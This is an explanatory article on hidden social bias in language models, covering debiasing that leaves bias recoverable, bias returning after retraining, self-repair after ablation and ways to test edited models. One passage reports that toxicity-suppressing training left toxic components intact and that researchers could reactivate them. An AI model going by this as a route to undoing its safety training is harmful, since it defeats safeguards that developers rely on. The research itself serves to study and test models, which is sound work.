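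Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiasing had removed the gender information. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original bias in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased vectors, and it predicted the original bias of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy. For vectors debiased by a different method, the groups matched in 85.6% of cases and the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

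Debiasing changes a word's relation to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its relation to other words. "Nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so words that shared a gender bias still cluster together. Some of the gender information that can still be recovered isn't a stereotype, since the most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Professions are better evidence of remaining stereotypes, because the correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after debiasing.

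### Bringing the bias back

A group in the debiased vectors does harm only if something uses it. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested how easily that can happen. They trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they measured the gap between how often the model correctly identified the women and the men who held it. They then correlated these gaps with the share of women in each occupation. A correlation near zero means the model's errors don't follow the stereotype.

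The correlation was 0.76 with the original, unbalanced training data. It fell to 0.32 when the researchers discarded biographies until every occupation had equal numbers of men and women. They then froze the language model and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data. The correlation rose to 0.70, so most of the improvement had depended on that layer. Some other improvements lasted. For example, almost no bias returned on a measure that compares what a predicted occupation implies about a man's true occupation and a woman's.

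How easily a probe could learn to read gender from the model's internal states roughly predicted how much bias came back. The probe is therefore a useful warning, although Orgad and colleagues caution that an internal bias with no effect on a concrete task is "only theoretically harmful".

Further training can also leave unwanted components in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium to prefer non-toxic text, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The training barely changed the feedforward vectors that promote toxic words. Small changes throughout the network had reduced the vectors' activations, and the researchers could reactivate them to make the model toxic again. Toxicity isn't a social bias, but a developer who checks only a model's text could miss components that remain inside it in either case.

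### An internal score for expertise

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for hidden bias in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote sentences in which a user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") or a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). They took the average state in one middle layer on the expert sentences and subtracted the average on the novice sentences to get a direction for expertise. A prompt's expertise score is how far the state at its last token lies along this direction.

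The researchers used GPT-5 to write 100 work questions for each of 20 professions. They added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to each question, with or without the user's profession, and changed only the demographic word between groups. Five answers per question gave 10,000 answers for each group.

If a model treats the user as an expert, its answers should be more complex. Fuentes and Mueller measured this by averaging two standard readability formulas:

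grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

difficulty = 0.1579 × percentage of advanced words + 0.0496 × words per sentence

An answer with 20 words per sentence, 1.5 syllables per word and 30% advanced words scores 9.9 and 5.7, which average to a reading level of 7.8.

In basic checks, the expertise score was higher when the user's profession matched the question and higher for adults than for children, as expected. But it also shifted with race and gender, which are not evidence of expertise. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers barely changed with race or gender.

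Socioeconomic status was the exception. In most professions, all three models wrote simpler answers for users who described themselves as low-income. This gap appeared with instruction tuning, so training meant to make the models more helpful seems to have introduced it.

The evidence on race and gender is less settled than Fuentes and Mueller suggest. In the caption to their main chart, they report no significant differences by gender or race, but they don't make clear whether this applies to the internal scores, the reading levels or both. They also acknowledge that their study is limited by its use of a few fixed templates and only two model families.

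### Does the model use the difference?

A difference that researchers can detect inside a model does not necessarily affect its output. To test whether the expertise direction can affect output, Fuentes and Mueller steered the models along it, which raised or lowered the reading level of the answers. They then gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that suggested different races and genders, and steered again. The table shows the share of candidates the models would hire.

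| Model | Steered towards novice | Not steered | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can clearly influence hiring decisions, but the steering added or subtracted at least five times the average difference between expert and novice sentences. A demographic word causes far smaller shifts, and it is unclear whether those also influence decisions.

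The effect may not be specific to expertise either. Steering Llama-3-8B along a direction for collaboration or adaptability raised its hiring rate to 100%. Without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, the opposite of what we would expect if it hired for expertise.

Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller write that the internal signals did differ in this task, but their appendix reports no significant differences in the scores for those signals. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the four groups' average scores ranged from 67.0 to 67.3. Their evidence of hidden bias therefore comes from the work questions.

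Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high internal expertise scores but simpler answers, so its income bias probably reached the answers by some route other than that score. A more direct test would be to change the score on the "woman" prompt to its value on the "man" prompt and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stayed the same, the difference in scores would be harmless on that question, though it could still matter in another setting. The models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, for instance, showed large racial gaps only when the prompt described a real company.

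### Alignment training and implicit bias

Developers usually give a model alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that this training can reduce bias on direct questions and increase it on indirect ones. They asked Llama 3 70B directly how far it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", and indirectly by having it pair the words itself.

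| Share of biased responses | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | About 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |

When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit bias fell to 38.5%. When they made clear that the words were colours, the bias was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. The researchers suggest that the aligned model treats "black" as a colour in these prompts, so its training to be careful about race has no effect.

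They tested this explanation on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its internal states for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned model's states favoured colour, while the unaligned model's were close to neutral. They then replaced the states in the implicit prompts with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", which lowered the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

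Fine-tuning the model to interpret the two words as races lowered the bias further, to 42.4%. Changing only layers 1 to 20 worked equally well and left fewer questions without a clear answer (3.7%, compared with 16.8% when changing every layer). Bias on the explicit prompts and on BBQ also fell. An edit that weakens a model's representation of race could therefore increase bias on prompts like these.

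These experiments are good evidence that the interpretation of the words matters, but the 8B model is poorly suited to studying hidden bias. It gave biased responses to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its answers didn't look fair to begin with. The model may also pair "black" with "guilty" partly because of colour symbolism, which would fit the much lower figure for names. Sun and colleagues count any association that someone could plausibly interpret as racial, and note that they studied only these two words in one model family.

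Other models' results also vary with the kind of test. *Redirected, Not Removed*, by Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), reports differences of up to 0.43 in one model's stereotype score, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a word-association test by Bai and colleagues that found biases in the expected direction on 15 topics, despite the models' safeguards.

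### When later components make up for a missing one

Removing a biased component can also have less effect than expected because other components compensate, which is called self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing them reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" from 2.57 to only 2.29, because eight backup heads take over.

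Self-repair isn't limited to this task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied single heads on ordinary text. They measured

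self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

Part of self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. The growth should matter less for bias scores that compare two words. If everything grows by 2%, a score of 10 for "she" rises by 0.2, but a lead of 2 over "he" rises by only 0.04.

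A newer explanation is that the later components were already working against the one that researchers removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened a few important neurons step by step while four models judged whether statements were true. The contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

λ is the strength of the earlier signal (1 normally, 0 when it is absent), b is what the component contributes without that signal, and γ is the component's response to the signal. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ, meaning they opposed the signal. The researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion may differ among other components.

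The value of b matters a great deal for an edit. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the lead of "she" over "he" after "nurse", and a later neuron has a γ of −0.7 (all the numbers are invented):

| | Head | Later neuron | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, before removing the head | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| b = 0, after | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = 0.7, before removing the head | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| b = 0.7, after | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

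Removing the head lowers the bias by only 0.3 in both cases, although the head contributed 1.0, so a search that relies on ablation would underestimate the head's effect. No bias remains when b is 0, but most of it remains when b is 0.7, and someone checking that second result might wrongly conclude that the head contributed little to the bias. The search would also miss the neuron, since removing it from the intact model changes nothing.

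An edit can also pass a bias test but fail on other sentences, because self-repair varies between prompts. Backup components may restore the bias in sentences that weren't tested. For one head that Rushing and Nanda studied, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They are less worried about self-repair when searching for components, because the most important ones usually stand out even when it hides part of their effect. All these experiments used names, facts or ordinary text, so the size of the problem for stereotypes is unknown.

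### Testing for what is left

To find backup components, researchers can repeat the search after the edit. Gong and colleagues' method removes the chosen components, then ablates each remaining one and calculates

growth = effect of removing it after the edit − effect of removing it before

A backup has a large growth score, which a component that was always important does not necessarily have. On the "Mary and John" task, ranking components by growth score scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, where guessing would score 0.5. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. For a stereotype, the effect to measure would be the change in the gap between "she" and "he". The search is also worth repeating after fine-tuning, since Jeoung and Diesner found different heads at the top of their rankings after debiasing.

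To check whether the edited model still represents the stereotype, researchers can train a probe to predict the stereotyped gender of professions, then test it on sentences without pronouns about professions used in neither the edit nor the training. They can also try a non-linear classifier, as Gonen and Goldberg did, because an edit that removes one direction may leave the information in another form. If the probe succeeds, activation patching can show whether the model uses that information. If it fails, the result is weak evidence of fairness. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) similarly notes that a low score on its own measure means only that the method detected no shift.

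Tests of the model's answers should include indirect questions, such as word pairings, and realistic tasks where only a name indicates the group. The most informative test depends on how people will use the model. For a fixed model that only screens résumés, differences in how it treats otherwise identical résumés from different groups matter more than anything a probe finds. If a developer releases the weights, other people may train the model further, and in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, retraining only the final layer brought back much of the bias. The developer should therefore retrain that layer on ordinary data in both the edited and the original model, and compare their bias.
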